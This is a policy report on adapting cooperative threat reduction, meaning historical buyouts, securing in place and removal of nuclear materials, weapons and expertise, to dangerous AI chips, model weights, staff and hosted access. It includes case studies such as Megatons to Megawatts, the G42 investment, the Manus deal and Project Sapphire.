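# Buying out, securing and removing dangerous AI capabilities in weakly governed hands

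## What is to be controlled and the three ways to act

Cooperative threat reduction means helping another state secure or destroy its weapons and weapons materials, and paying for the work. The United States began it in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and its nuclear arsenal was left in four countries. The work covered chemical weapons from the start and later expanded to biological dangers and to more than 30 countries. The same problem arises whenever someone holds something dangerous and cannot or will not guard it. Policy researchers now raise this worry about artificial intelligence (AI), where the dangerous thing may be a hall full of chips or a single computer file.

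### The four components of a capability

In this report, a capability is the power to do something dangerous. It has four components: material or equipment, information, skilled people, and access to services.

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20% of the isotope U-235. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The nearest AI counterpart to these materials is the specialised chip. The Center for a New American Security (2025) explains that advanced models depend on vast numbers of these chips in large data centres, for both training and everyday use.

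Information here means bomb designs or, for AI, model weights. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Designs and weights are both explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the security of weights and of "algorithmic secrets" (a laboratory's training methods) as separate problems. That seems right, since a thief can run one model with stolen weights but can train others with stolen methods.

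The people are bomb designers and model trainers. They have explicit knowledge and also tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice and personal contact), which documents do not fully convey.

Access to services is the least obvious component. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad depends on the supplier for every reload. Similarly, someone who uses a model hosted on its provider's or a partner's servers needs the provider for every answer and can be cut off by it. Access can also substitute for the other components. *AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, cites reports that Chinese entities have used cloud computing to reach American chips they could not legally buy. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, turns access into information.

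Weapons need services too. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a 1994 document by Vitaly Kataev, a manager in Russia's military industry. He wrote that Soviet warheads had a permitted life of 12 years and that Ukraine would soon be asking Russia to take its ageing ones away. Kataev was hardly neutral, but his document points to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which is that a warhead decays without upkeep and a weights file does not.

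### The Soviet collapse and the Nunn-Lugar law

A weakly governed actor is a state, firm, laboratory or group that holds a dangerous capability without the means, rules or will to keep it safe. The Soviet successor states of the early 1990s are the standard case. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan held some 30,000 nuclear weapons, alongside about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and a large biological programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). A CIA list from September 1991 placed 3,429 strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range missiles and bombers, outside Russia. Kazakhstan alone inherited 1,410 warheads and the world's largest bioweapons plant, according to the same organisation's *Project Sapphire* (2014). Moscow had codes to block unauthorised use of the longer-range warheads, but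 the Wisconsin Project's *The Soviet Nuclear Breakup* warned that the short-range ones had less protection.

In 1994 the US embassy in Moscow reported that Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police's control of the whole society and on the isolation of materials and specialists. Individual sites lacked the protective measures usual at American ones, so they were poorly protected once the police state collapsed. By July 1994 workers at the two nuclear weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had also gone three months without pay, according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) posted. The KGB's controls on the movement of weapons scientists had weakened, and the Heritage Foundation, in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, cited press reports that Iran and Libya were trying to recruit them.

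The usual tools, deterrence and export control, did not suit this problem. Deterrence threatens a government with retaliation for something it might decide to do, but the fear in 1991 was of a theft or private sale that no government had decided on, and an American threat would not help pay the guards. Export control needs a state that issues licences and watches its borders, and three of these four states were only just coming into being.

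After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed to pay for the work directly. They attached their plan to a bill on a European arms treaty, and President George H. W. Bush signed it that December. The *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* let the president move up to $400 million out of the existing defence budget. Congress named three dangers in the act: an unsafe division of the weapons among the successor states; their seizure, theft, sale or use; and the transfer abroad of weapons, components or "weapons know-how". The act permitted a narrower range of work, which covered destroying weapons, moving and storing them safely until then, and setting up verifiable safeguards against their spread. It had no separate provision for scientists, but Congress later added one. The US Code chapter *Demilitarization of Former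 Soviet Union* lists preventing the diversion of weapons-related expertise as a separate type of programme.

The money came with conditions. The president had to certify that a recipient was committed to

- investing substantially in the dismantling itself,
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the destroyed weapons,
- keeping the old fissile material out of new warheads,
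- helping American verification,
- complying with arms control agreements, and
- respecting human rights.

Congress even provided for repayment in oil or other raw materials.

The official tally is the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers the former Soviet Union and Albania. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Dealt with by 31 May 2013 | Share of original stock |
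|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 100% |
| Declared chemical agent destroyed (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 10% |

The agency's own percentages are higher (82% for warheads, 75% for chemical agent) because they measure progress towards targets for 2018, which were lower than the original stocks. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons. The programme also upgraded security at 24 warhead storage sites, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with providing civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

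It is harder to say how much of this the money caused. Arms control treaties already required many of the missile and bomber cuts, and a "deactivated" warhead has left active service but has not necessarily been dismantled. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, said that even 99% success in controlling the arsenal could leave as many as 250 weapons loose. Blanton and Savranskaya write that none got away and give Nunn-Lugar much of the credit. But Cheney's figure came from an assumed failure rate, so it is a poor baseline. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), by the congressional auditors at GAO, found that most of the $400 million still had no specific project in July 1992, so in the first and most chaotic months the warheads' safety presumably owed more to the soldiers who already had custody of them. *Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early attack on the programme from the Cato Institute,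 complained that it had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy and done relatively little. The later tally answers much of that complaint for hardware, but there is no comparable count for expertise and working relationships. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), from the Congressional Research Service, recounts how Congress kept asking about that gap.

The programme also depended on the host's agreement throughout. By 2012 Russia could afford to guard its own weapons and disliked letting American contractors into military sites, and it let the main agreement lapse the following year. In late 2014 it refused further help with securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. A holder may be weakly governed only for a time, and outsiders can lose the chance to help while the dangerous material is still there.

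### Buying out, securing in place, withdrawing

An outside government has three means of dealing with such a holder.

To *buy out* is to pay a holder to give up a capability, or the right to use or sell it. The largest example is a 20-year contract signed in 1994, under which 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Russian warheads became fuel for American power stations. Down-blending made this technically possible by diluting the uranium until it was no longer usable in weapons.

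*Securing in place* means leaving the capability with its holder but protecting it against theft, leakage and misuse, as at the 24 storage sites.

To *withdraw* is to end a holder's possession or use, by carrying the thing away, destroying it or cutting off access. In Project Sapphire, in 1994, an American team flew more than half a ton of HEU out of Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's help. Withdrawal can also happen without the holder's knowledge. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told the US secretary of state that Russia was considering quietly disabling missiles in the other republics by swapping one minor component during routine maintenance.

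Real operations mix the three methods. The uranium contract was a purchase that also permanently removed the material from weapons use. Which method suits a given component depends largely on four questions.

| Component | Can it be counted? | Can it be copied? | Does the holder consent? | How soon could it be replaced? | Means that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material and equipment (HEU, chips) | Yes, by weight or serial number | No | Must agree, short of seizure | HEU: years, without an enrichment plant. Chips: once another seller turns up | Buy out or withdraw; secure what has to stay |
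| Information (designs, weights) | The original, yes; copies, no | Yes, almost free | Must agree, and could keep a copy | At once, from any copy | Secure in place, before a leak |
| People (bomb designers, model trainers) | Yes, though what they know is not | Slowly, by teaching | Each person decides | Years of training | Buy out, by paying for other work |
| Access (fuel supply, hosted models) | Yes, by contract or account | No, though distillation comes close | The supplier's consent is enough | Once another supplier steps in | Withdraw |

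Counting matters because it determines what an inspector can conclude. To inspectors, completeness means that a holder has declared or surrendered everything it had, and continuity of knowledge means having an unbroken record of where material is and how much there is. Both are achievable with effort for drums of uranium, but a single unrecorded copy of a weights file defeats both. A buyer who pays for the file's deletion has only the seller's word that no copy exists.

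### Which AI holders are weakly governed?

Four kinds of AI holder could come under the term in 2026, and it fits them unequally.

A developer with valuable weights and poor security comes closest to the Soviet case, because it holds something that others want to steal and it might welcome help. But such a firm may have plenty of money and a working state around it, so it may instead lack the will to improve its security, or a rule that compels it to. A government could order the firm to improve, whereas orders would have been of little use in 1992, when guards were unpaid.

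Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most disputed case. Barnett and Scher expect that open release of highly capable models would drastically raise the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. Research institutions affiliated with the Chinese army have already built a military intelligence tool on Meta's open Llama model, according to Reuters reporting cited by the American Action Forum. But *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes open-source communities as a durable counterweight to a market that a few companies dominate. Publishers also release these models by choice, not through a failure to guard them, and cannot take them back. US policy has reflected this. A rule described in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*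 (2025) restricted transfers of the weights of advanced closed models but expressly exempted open publication. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the next administration announced in May 2025 that it would revoke even that rule.

Buyers of smuggled chips may be well organised. Those working for a rival government are better described as hostile than weakly governed, and hostile holders rarely agree to sell or to let inspectors in. Criminal users of hosted models mostly have only an account, and there is no reason to pay them for it because the provider can close it without their consent.

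### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

All of this assumes that nuclear history has something to teach AI policy, which many specialists doubt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from one field for the other and collected the objections to doing so. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military hardware. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also moves faster, software is hard to detect, and no event has produced the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. The popular comparison between chips and uranium has known limits too, since chips give off no radiation for a detector to find and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. Makrehchi accepts the nuclear comparison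 for the scale of possible harm but notes that bombs need rare materials and complex plants, while models spread easily once their weights are out, perhaps too fast for treaties.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that it can be useful without a close likeness. Nuclear strategy supplies developed concepts for rivalry and deterrence, and its bold early plans for international control make bold plans for AI easier to discuss. Its failures are also instructive. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Some of the reviewed authors go further and argue for borrowing actual methods. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking some past nuclear ones, provided that inspectors concentrate on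 chips.

The objections are not equally serious for threat reduction. The lack of consensus on risk matters less than it would for a global treaty, because Nunn-Lugar needed only a payer and a host who each saw some advantage. In a 1992 letter, Evgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans meant to inventory Russia's weapons and bring them under US control, but he also thought mutually beneficial agreements were possible. Private ownership may even help, since a company can sign a contract more easily than a ministry can. The objection about copying is much more serious, because most of the programme's countable successes involved things that nobody can duplicate quickly. Trust is a further difficulty for securing capabilities in place. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety assistance, also among the 43 works, found that the more complex the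 technology, the more each side must reveal to give or accept help. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to reveal little.

Nobody seems to have worked out a "Nunn-Lugar for AI" in any detail. Hatz's survey covers atomic diplomacy, inspection agencies and reactor regulation but does not discuss Nunn-Lugar. Among the proposals it does cover, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is perhaps the nearest to a purchase, because it combines sharing AI's benefits with limiting chips for countries that stay outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China track chips and cap the size of training runs, which would be a treaty between strong states rather than an offer of help to a weak holder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China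 Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) provides the closest institutional link, suggesting that the US national laboratories, including Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center, help run expert dialogues on AI. Barnett and Scher list how a government could promote strong security for model weights as an open research question.

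## Buying out: what the money gets and how it can backfire

The simplest approach is to buy the dangerous thing itself, such as uranium or missiles. Governments and companies have also paid others to promise not to sell to anyone else, paid them to change business partners, and bought whole organisations with their staff. Paying salaries to weapons scientists is similar, since it buys their time. Any such payment is useful to the extent that it reduces how much of the capability others can still get. That reduction can be far smaller than the amount bought.

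### Four weapons purchases

The first big buyer was the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain set up in 1944 under General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project. Groves needed uranium for the bomb and, according to the Nuclear Museum, also wanted to keep ore from the Soviet Union. Under a 1944 agreement with Belgium, published by the State Department, the Trust was to contract for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and Belgium agreed to keep control of the ores in all its territories. A Department of Energy record of a government contract with the same seller, African Metals, lists a price of $1.25 a pound. The lots in that contract add up to about 3.4 million pounds of oxide, so it may well cover the same ore, for a total of roughly $4 million.

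The Trust also paid for control over unmined ore. According to State Department papers from 1945, Groves reported that the Trust was seeking complete control of Portugal's deposits, which were big enough to support another country's experiments. In Brazil, it first obtained an agreement on monazite sand, a source of thorium, and only later decided to buy some.

The purchases succeeded in supplying the United States. According to American figures given in The Conversation, 1,440 tons of uranium concentrates came from the Congo in 1947, 137 from Canada and none from American soil. The purchases did much less to keep uranium from others, because the Soviet Union found ore elsewhere and tested a bomb in August 1949. Belgium also asked for more money. By 1951, according to a note in the State Department papers, its government was telling the Americans that neither the public nor parliament would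 accept a deal without a substantial rise in uranium taxes, which would raise the ore's price. American officials objected, in another State Department document, that they had paid an "equitable price" and that their weapons already protected Belgium.

The HEU Purchase Agreement of February 1993, which led to the 20-year contract for 500 tons of Russian warhead uranium, was far larger. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed the idea in 1991. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, describes the deal from the Russian side. Both are former officials, and Rybachenkov defended the agreement before the Russian parliament, so they are hardly neutral, but they are frank about its troubles. Russia would not let the uranium leave undiluted because its exact isotopic composition was secret. Neff also wanted the dilution done in Russia,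 to keep as many nuclear workers as possible in their jobs.

By 2000 Russian plants were turning 30 tons of HEU a year into 900 tons of fuel. If the HEU was 90% U-235, it contained 27 tons of the isotope. The other 870 tons were uranium enriched to 1.5%, which contained about 13 more. The fuel was therefore roughly 4.5% U-235, within the range that power stations use.

A trade dispute nearly ended the deal. The contract priced enrichment work separately from the natural uranium that the fuel would otherwise have required. In 1996 Congress privatised USEC, the American buyer, and limited sales of that natural uranium in the United States, so USEC could no longer pay for it. Deliveries stopped for more than six months. In March 1999 the two governments agreed that Russia would take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium, and three Western companies took an option to buy it. That same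 year Russian nationalists tried to get parliament to pull out of the deal, arguing that the price was a fraction of what the uranium was worth. They failed, perhaps because the deal was then bringing in almost 3% of the Russian federal government's revenue.

The last fuel reached Baltimore in December 2013, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013). By then all 500 tons of HEU had become fuel, which World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* puts at 15,259 tons. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion, compared with the $12 billion expected at the start. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) gives only $8 billion, probably because it leaves out the natural uranium that Russia sold separately. Russia declined to extend the agreement, although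 by Western estimates it had another 700 tons of HEU. A spokesman for Rosatom, the state nuclear company, told The Moscow Times that no other country had diluted 500 tons and asked, "Why should we do even more?"

In a small, quick deal in October 1997, the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova, along with 500 air-to-air missiles and all the spare parts at the base, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran*. American officials described 14 of the planes as wired to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia's defense minister disputed that, but the description allowed the Pentagon to use Nunn-Lugar money, as it had for Kazakhstan's uranium three years earlier. William Cohen, the US defense secretary, announced the purchase in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997) while transport planes were carrying the jets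 to Ohio. Moldova had tried for years to sell its MiGs, and Iran had made inquiries, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The price was secret. National Security Journal puts it at about $40 million but offers little evidence for the figure.

The CIA had less luck with Stingers, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles that the United States gave Afghan rebels in the 1980s. In July 1993 it asked for $55 million to buy back hundreds of them, more than five times its previous allocation, because other buyers were outbidding its agents. The black-market price was at least $100,000 per missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993). After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the buyers had recovered 26 missiles and that 200 were still missing. Owners were getting $120,000 per missile,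 up from $65,000 in the early 1990s. Weapons analysts told the broadcaster RFE/RL that some Stingers may never have left Pakistan and that the missing ones were probably too old to work. The United States may therefore have been paying almost twice as much for missiles that no longer worked.

The unit prices below are calculated from these figures.

| Purchase | Amount | Total price | Unit price | What others could still get |
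|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore, 1944 | 3.44 million pounds of oxide | About $4 million, if the contract above covers it | $1.25 a pound | Ore elsewhere, including under Soviet control |
| Russian HEU, 1993–2013 | 500 tons | About $17 billion | $34,000 a kilogram | Nothing from the 500 tons, but Russia kept about 700 more and its enrichment plants |
| Moldovan MiG-29s, 1997 | 21 aircraft, 500 missiles | About $40 million | $1.9 million an aircraft | The same type of aircraft from Russia |
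| Stingers, from the early 1990s | Hundreds sought | $55 million requested in 1993 | $65,000, later $120,000 | Some 200 missiles, many probably dead |

### New supply, hold-outs and future threats

A buyout can remove fewer weapons than it buys if the price attracts new supply. Suppose unsafe holders have 1,000 units of some weapon, and a government buys 300 of them at $10,000 each, spending $3 million. Word of the price spreads, and makers and thieves bring 120 new units to market. Unsafe holders now have 1,000 − 300 + 120 = 820 units. The government has spent $3 million for a net reduction of 180 units, or about $16,700 per unit.

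More generally, if each unit bought draws in a fraction *f* of a new one, the cost per unit of net reduction is the price divided by (1 − *f*). Here *f* is 0.4. At 0.9 that cost is ten times the price, and at 1 the purchases produce no net reduction. Buying the 120 newcomers as well draws in 48 more, and so on, so the cost per unit stays at $16,700.

Moldova could not build more MiGs, so *f* was close to zero there. Russia could certainly have made more HEU, but it had no reason to, because the agreement paid only reactor-fuel prices. Enriching uranium to 90% and then diluting it takes more work than enriching it straight to 4.5%, so making new bomb material to sell under the agreement would have lost money. The low price, which Russian nationalists complained about, was therefore one of the deal's best features. A programme to buy smuggled AI chips would fare much worse, because factories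 produce more chips every month and a government paying black-market prices would be financing further smuggling.

Hold-outs are a separate problem, as the Stinger buyback shows. An owner who sold in the early 1990s got about half as much as one who waited a decade. Once sellers expect the price to rise, each has a reason to sell last, and the buyer pays the most for the units that are hardest to get.

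A purchase can also encourage threats. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2016) models an owner who would like to cut down a forest and a buyer who wants to keep it standing. The buyer is in no hurry to pay while the forest stands, so the owner has to be willing to cut. In the model, the more the buyer values the forest, the less likely it is to survive. Roughly, this is because an owner who expects a large payment will wait for it even when the chance of getting it soon is small, so the sale comes later and the forest may be gone by then. Having several interested buyers makes the problem worse, presumably because each hopes that another will pay.

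Weapons differ from forests, but a holder who lets it be known that Iran has been in touch is using a similar tactic. That gives a buyer good reason to keep its prices secret, as the United States tried to do in Moldova. RFE/RL reported that the contract bound both governments to secrecy, but Moldova's finance minister was soon talking about how the sale had helped the budget.

### Buying the right to produce

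If a purchase draws in new supply, the buyer can try to buy the source instead. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, analyzes this option for a group of countries that want less fossil fuel burned while the rest of the world doesn't care. Other countries offset part of the group's cuts, burning more when its lower demand reduces the world price and mining more when its lower supply raises the price. Most estimates put this leakage at 5% to 25% of the group's cuts.

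Harstad proposes buying foreign deposits and leaving them in the ground, starting with those that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $50 a ton, one seam costs $45 a ton to dig, and each ton burned does the group $20 of harm. The owner makes only $5 a ton from digging, so any payment between $5 and $20 a ton to leave the coal alone benefits both sides. Buying the coal after it is mined would cost $50 a ton, and the extra demand would lead other owners to dig more. Once the group owns the marginal seams, it can also cut its own mining without the somewhat higher price bringing out extra coal elsewhere. In the basic model, this leads to the best possible outcome for all countries combined, even though some never join the group.

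The argument holds only if the sources are easy to identify and protect, their owners earn little from them, and new sources are rare. Otherwise, Harstad acknowledges, owners search for new deposits to sell, buyers put off paying, and a government may nationalise what it has just sold. Where nationalisation is a serious risk, the paper suggests leasing, which means paying the owner not to dig for now.

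The Combined Development Trust is the closest to this among the weapons cases, since it bought mineral rights as well as ore. It ran into two of these difficulties: high demand led everyone to search for uranium (the United States and Britain themselves made an agreement with South Africa in 1950), and Belgium reopened the terms.

The closest AI equivalent of a coal seam is an advanced chip factory. These factories are few and impossible to hide, which makes them suitable for a buyout, but they are also extremely profitable, so nobody will sell the right to run one cheaply. Model weights are unsuitable because they are so easy to copy.

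### When the seller can keep a copy

Paying a higher price does not stop the seller of a file from keeping a copy and selling it again the next day.

Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, suggested a way around this for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system. In *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, Geer (2014) proposed that the US government openly buy every vulnerability on offer at ten times any competing bid, then publish them all. Publication lets the software's makers fix the flaws, so copies kept by sellers or stockpiled by foreign governments soon become worthless, and the buyer never has to find out who holds them.

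The plan also turns the usual problems of a buyback to the buyer's advantage. High prices attract more people to the search for flaws, which helps the buyer because the flaws they find already exist. A hold-out who refuses to deal with Americans risks losing the flaw's entire value when somebody else finds and sells it.

Geer acknowledged that all this depends on vulnerabilities being scarce, a point he took from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Removing one flaw makes a real difference if there are six, but no measurable difference if there are 6,000. If flaws are that common, the programme only adds costs for taxpayers and the companies that have to repair them. Geer believed they were scarce enough. He added that machine-written code, with machine-written flaws, might change the analysis, though he couldn't tell in which direction.

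In 2026 AI both looks for flaws and writes much of the code that contains them, so it is still hard to tell whether the total number of flaws is rising or falling. Suppose new code adds 1,000 flaws a year, and people find and repair 20% of all existing flaws each year. The total then settles at 5,000, where repairs match additions. If AI raises the repair rate to 40%, the total falls to 2,500. But if AI also doubles the number of new flaws, the total returns to 5,000.

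Faster discovery strengthens one part of Geer's case, because someone else is more likely to find a hoarded flaw. But the government's price would now attract anyone who can afford to run a model, and the bill could grow much faster than the number of human experts would. Repair would probably become the bottleneck. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can fix them, publishing every flaw immediately gives attackers a list of unfixed ones. A 2026 version of the plan would probably have to pay for repairs as well as discoveries, and delay publication until the repairs are done.

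Geer's method works for some AI problems. A company that hosts a model can pay for a trick that gets around its safeguards and then block it, which makes every other copy of the trick less useful. The method does not work for model weights or weapon designs, because no repair makes them harmless and publishing them would only make them available to everyone.

### G42: paying for a change of partners

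In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a state-backed firm and the leading AI company of the United Arab Emirates. American politicians had criticised G42's alleged links to Chinese firms, including the equipment maker Huawei. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China* (2024) reported that before the investment, G42 had agreed with the US government to divest from China and turn to American technology. Microsoft (2024) said that its binding agreement with G42, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, covered security and compliance. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, told Fortune (2024) that replacing Huawei with Microsoft was "generally a positive development".

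Microsoft got shares for its money, so it is hard to tell how much of the money paid for the switch itself. Access to American chips was probably the stronger incentive, and Washington has continued to offer it since. A Commerce Department rule published in July 2026 lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. This exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or win a renewal. The rule does not define "US company", and export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) did not know how G42 could comply. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American firm. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without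 restructuring.

The arrangement therefore looks more like one of Harstad's leases than a sale. Washington has to keep up its side of the deal, but it can also stop, which gives it leverage over G42 that a one-off payment would not. That leverage is weaker if Washington badly wants something else from the Emirates. American military bases there have become more important since the war with Iran began, and the July rule mentioned Emirati cooperation in that war.

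Critics think the United States has given away too much. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States dropped the security conditions it had promised, and that model weights will be harder to protect from theft on Emirati soil. The article describes the July decision as ending all restrictions on chip sales to the Emirati government and G42. That is somewhat overstated, because the decision has an expiry date and exporters still need licences to sell to buyers outside the approved group, but the concern about weights remains valid. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports another objection, that G42 could rent its computing power to China.

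The deal took an important customer away from Huawei, but Huawei can still sell the same equipment to others. The deal also greatly increased the computing power in a country that Washington had worried about, in the hope that American suppliers would have more say over how G42 uses it.

### Manus: buying the whole organisation

Meta bought Manus in an ordinary commercial takeover to catch up with rivals. The purchase shows what can happen when a foreign buyer takes over an entire AI company and the government of the country where the company started objects.

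Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as building a website. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced its acquisition of Manus, for about $2 billion, on 29 December 2025 and completed it early in 2026. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. In March the authorities stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April, China's top planning agency banned the acquisition in a one-line statement, which the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called unexpected.

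The companies had several weeks to reverse the deal and return Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, but the process took longer. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it would delete some users' data from 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). It formally became independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The French news agency AFP described the undoing of a completed AI deal as unprecedented (Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus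 annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*).

This resembles the nationalisation risk in Harstad's paper, except that China made the company independent again rather than taking it over. Beijing still had power over Manus after its move to Singapore because some of the company's assets and, for a time, two of its founders were in China. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was meant mainly to deter similar deals. Anyone hoping to buy out a risky AI laboratory abroad would now need its home government's support first, much as the uranium deal needed Moscow's.

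Even if the purchase had stood, it would have removed little capability from the market. Manus's agent ran on models from outside suppliers such as Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026), and any competitor could pay for access to those models. Meta mainly bought a team and the software they had built around other companies' models. The reversal was also incomplete, since Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. Meta could delete users' data and hand back the company, but Meta's engineers still know whatever they learned from the code.

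## Removing material and equipment

Uranium, unlike know-how, is gone once a country has shipped it out, but removing it takes a lot of work. Somebody has to find the material, verify what it is, get the holder's consent, pay for it, pack it, transport it and find a place that will take it. Project Sapphire, the American airlift of uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, took almost a year, of which packing took only four weeks.

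### The offer from Ulba

The uranium was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Ulba had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarine, and the leftover material stayed there when the Soviet Union collapsed. The plant was almost bankrupt and its workers went months without pay, according to Togzhan Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022).

Accounts differ on how the Americans found out about the uranium. In Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*, Andy Weber, then a young diplomat at the US embassy in Almaty, says his car mechanic asked whether he wanted to buy some uranium and then introduced him to Vitaly Mette, the plant's director. Mette gave details only after months of dinners, vodka and hunting. In Kassenova's version, Kazakhstan's leaders had already decided to offer the uranium to the United States and used Mette as an informal messenger.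 Janet Bogue, another American diplomat, recalled that the science minister had confided in one of her colleagues on a ski trip.

If Mette was selling the bomb material for himself rather than acting for the state, Washington was encouraging a crime. Weber says the affair felt like a black-market deal at first. But RFE/RL notes that Mette became deputy prime minister in October 1994, which suggests that the government approved of what he had done.

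In December 1993 a go-between handed Weber a note describing 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% U-235. Estimates of how many bombs this could make range from 20 to 50. Weber cabled Washington, where many officials suspected a scam, and nothing happened for about a month. In January Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, took charge and said he wanted the uranium out within a month, according to *Half a Ton of Uranium -- and a Long Flight*, a Washington Post article reposted by neweurasia.

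### Eight samples

When President Nursultan Nazarbayev visited Washington in February 1994, Weber and his ambassador, William Courtney, met him privately at the official guest house to ask for the permission they needed to inspect the uranium. Nazarbayev agreed to let an expert in, on condition of strict secrecy. His agreement turned the approach into a deal between governments. The secrecy also protected the uranium, which had little other protection.

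Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, flew to the plant with Weber in early March, on tickets in false names. They found an antique-looking padlock and one guard with a pistol. Inside, steel buckets of uranium stood well apart on low platforms to prevent a chain reaction. The two men chose containers at random, and a technician filed shavings off one metal bar, which threw sparks.

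The samples taken from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant were eight solids and three solutions, containing less than 15 grams of uranium in all. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reported that laboratory tests put the average enrichment at 89.62%, within 0.7 percentage points of the plant's own figures. The tests also found traces of U-236, which meant that some of the uranium had probably come from fuel used in plutonium-producing reactors. The samples therefore revealed something about how the Soviet Union had made its material, which helps explain why American officials expected Moscow to be touchy about the transfer.

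Eight samples could confirm the quality of the uranium, but not that the Ulba plant had shown the Americans all of it. The plant tracked its stock by hand in record books, without chemical assays or radiation sensors, according to The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*. The Americans eventually removed more than the declared inventory, William Potter wrote in Transitions in 1995, so the plant's records were wrong.

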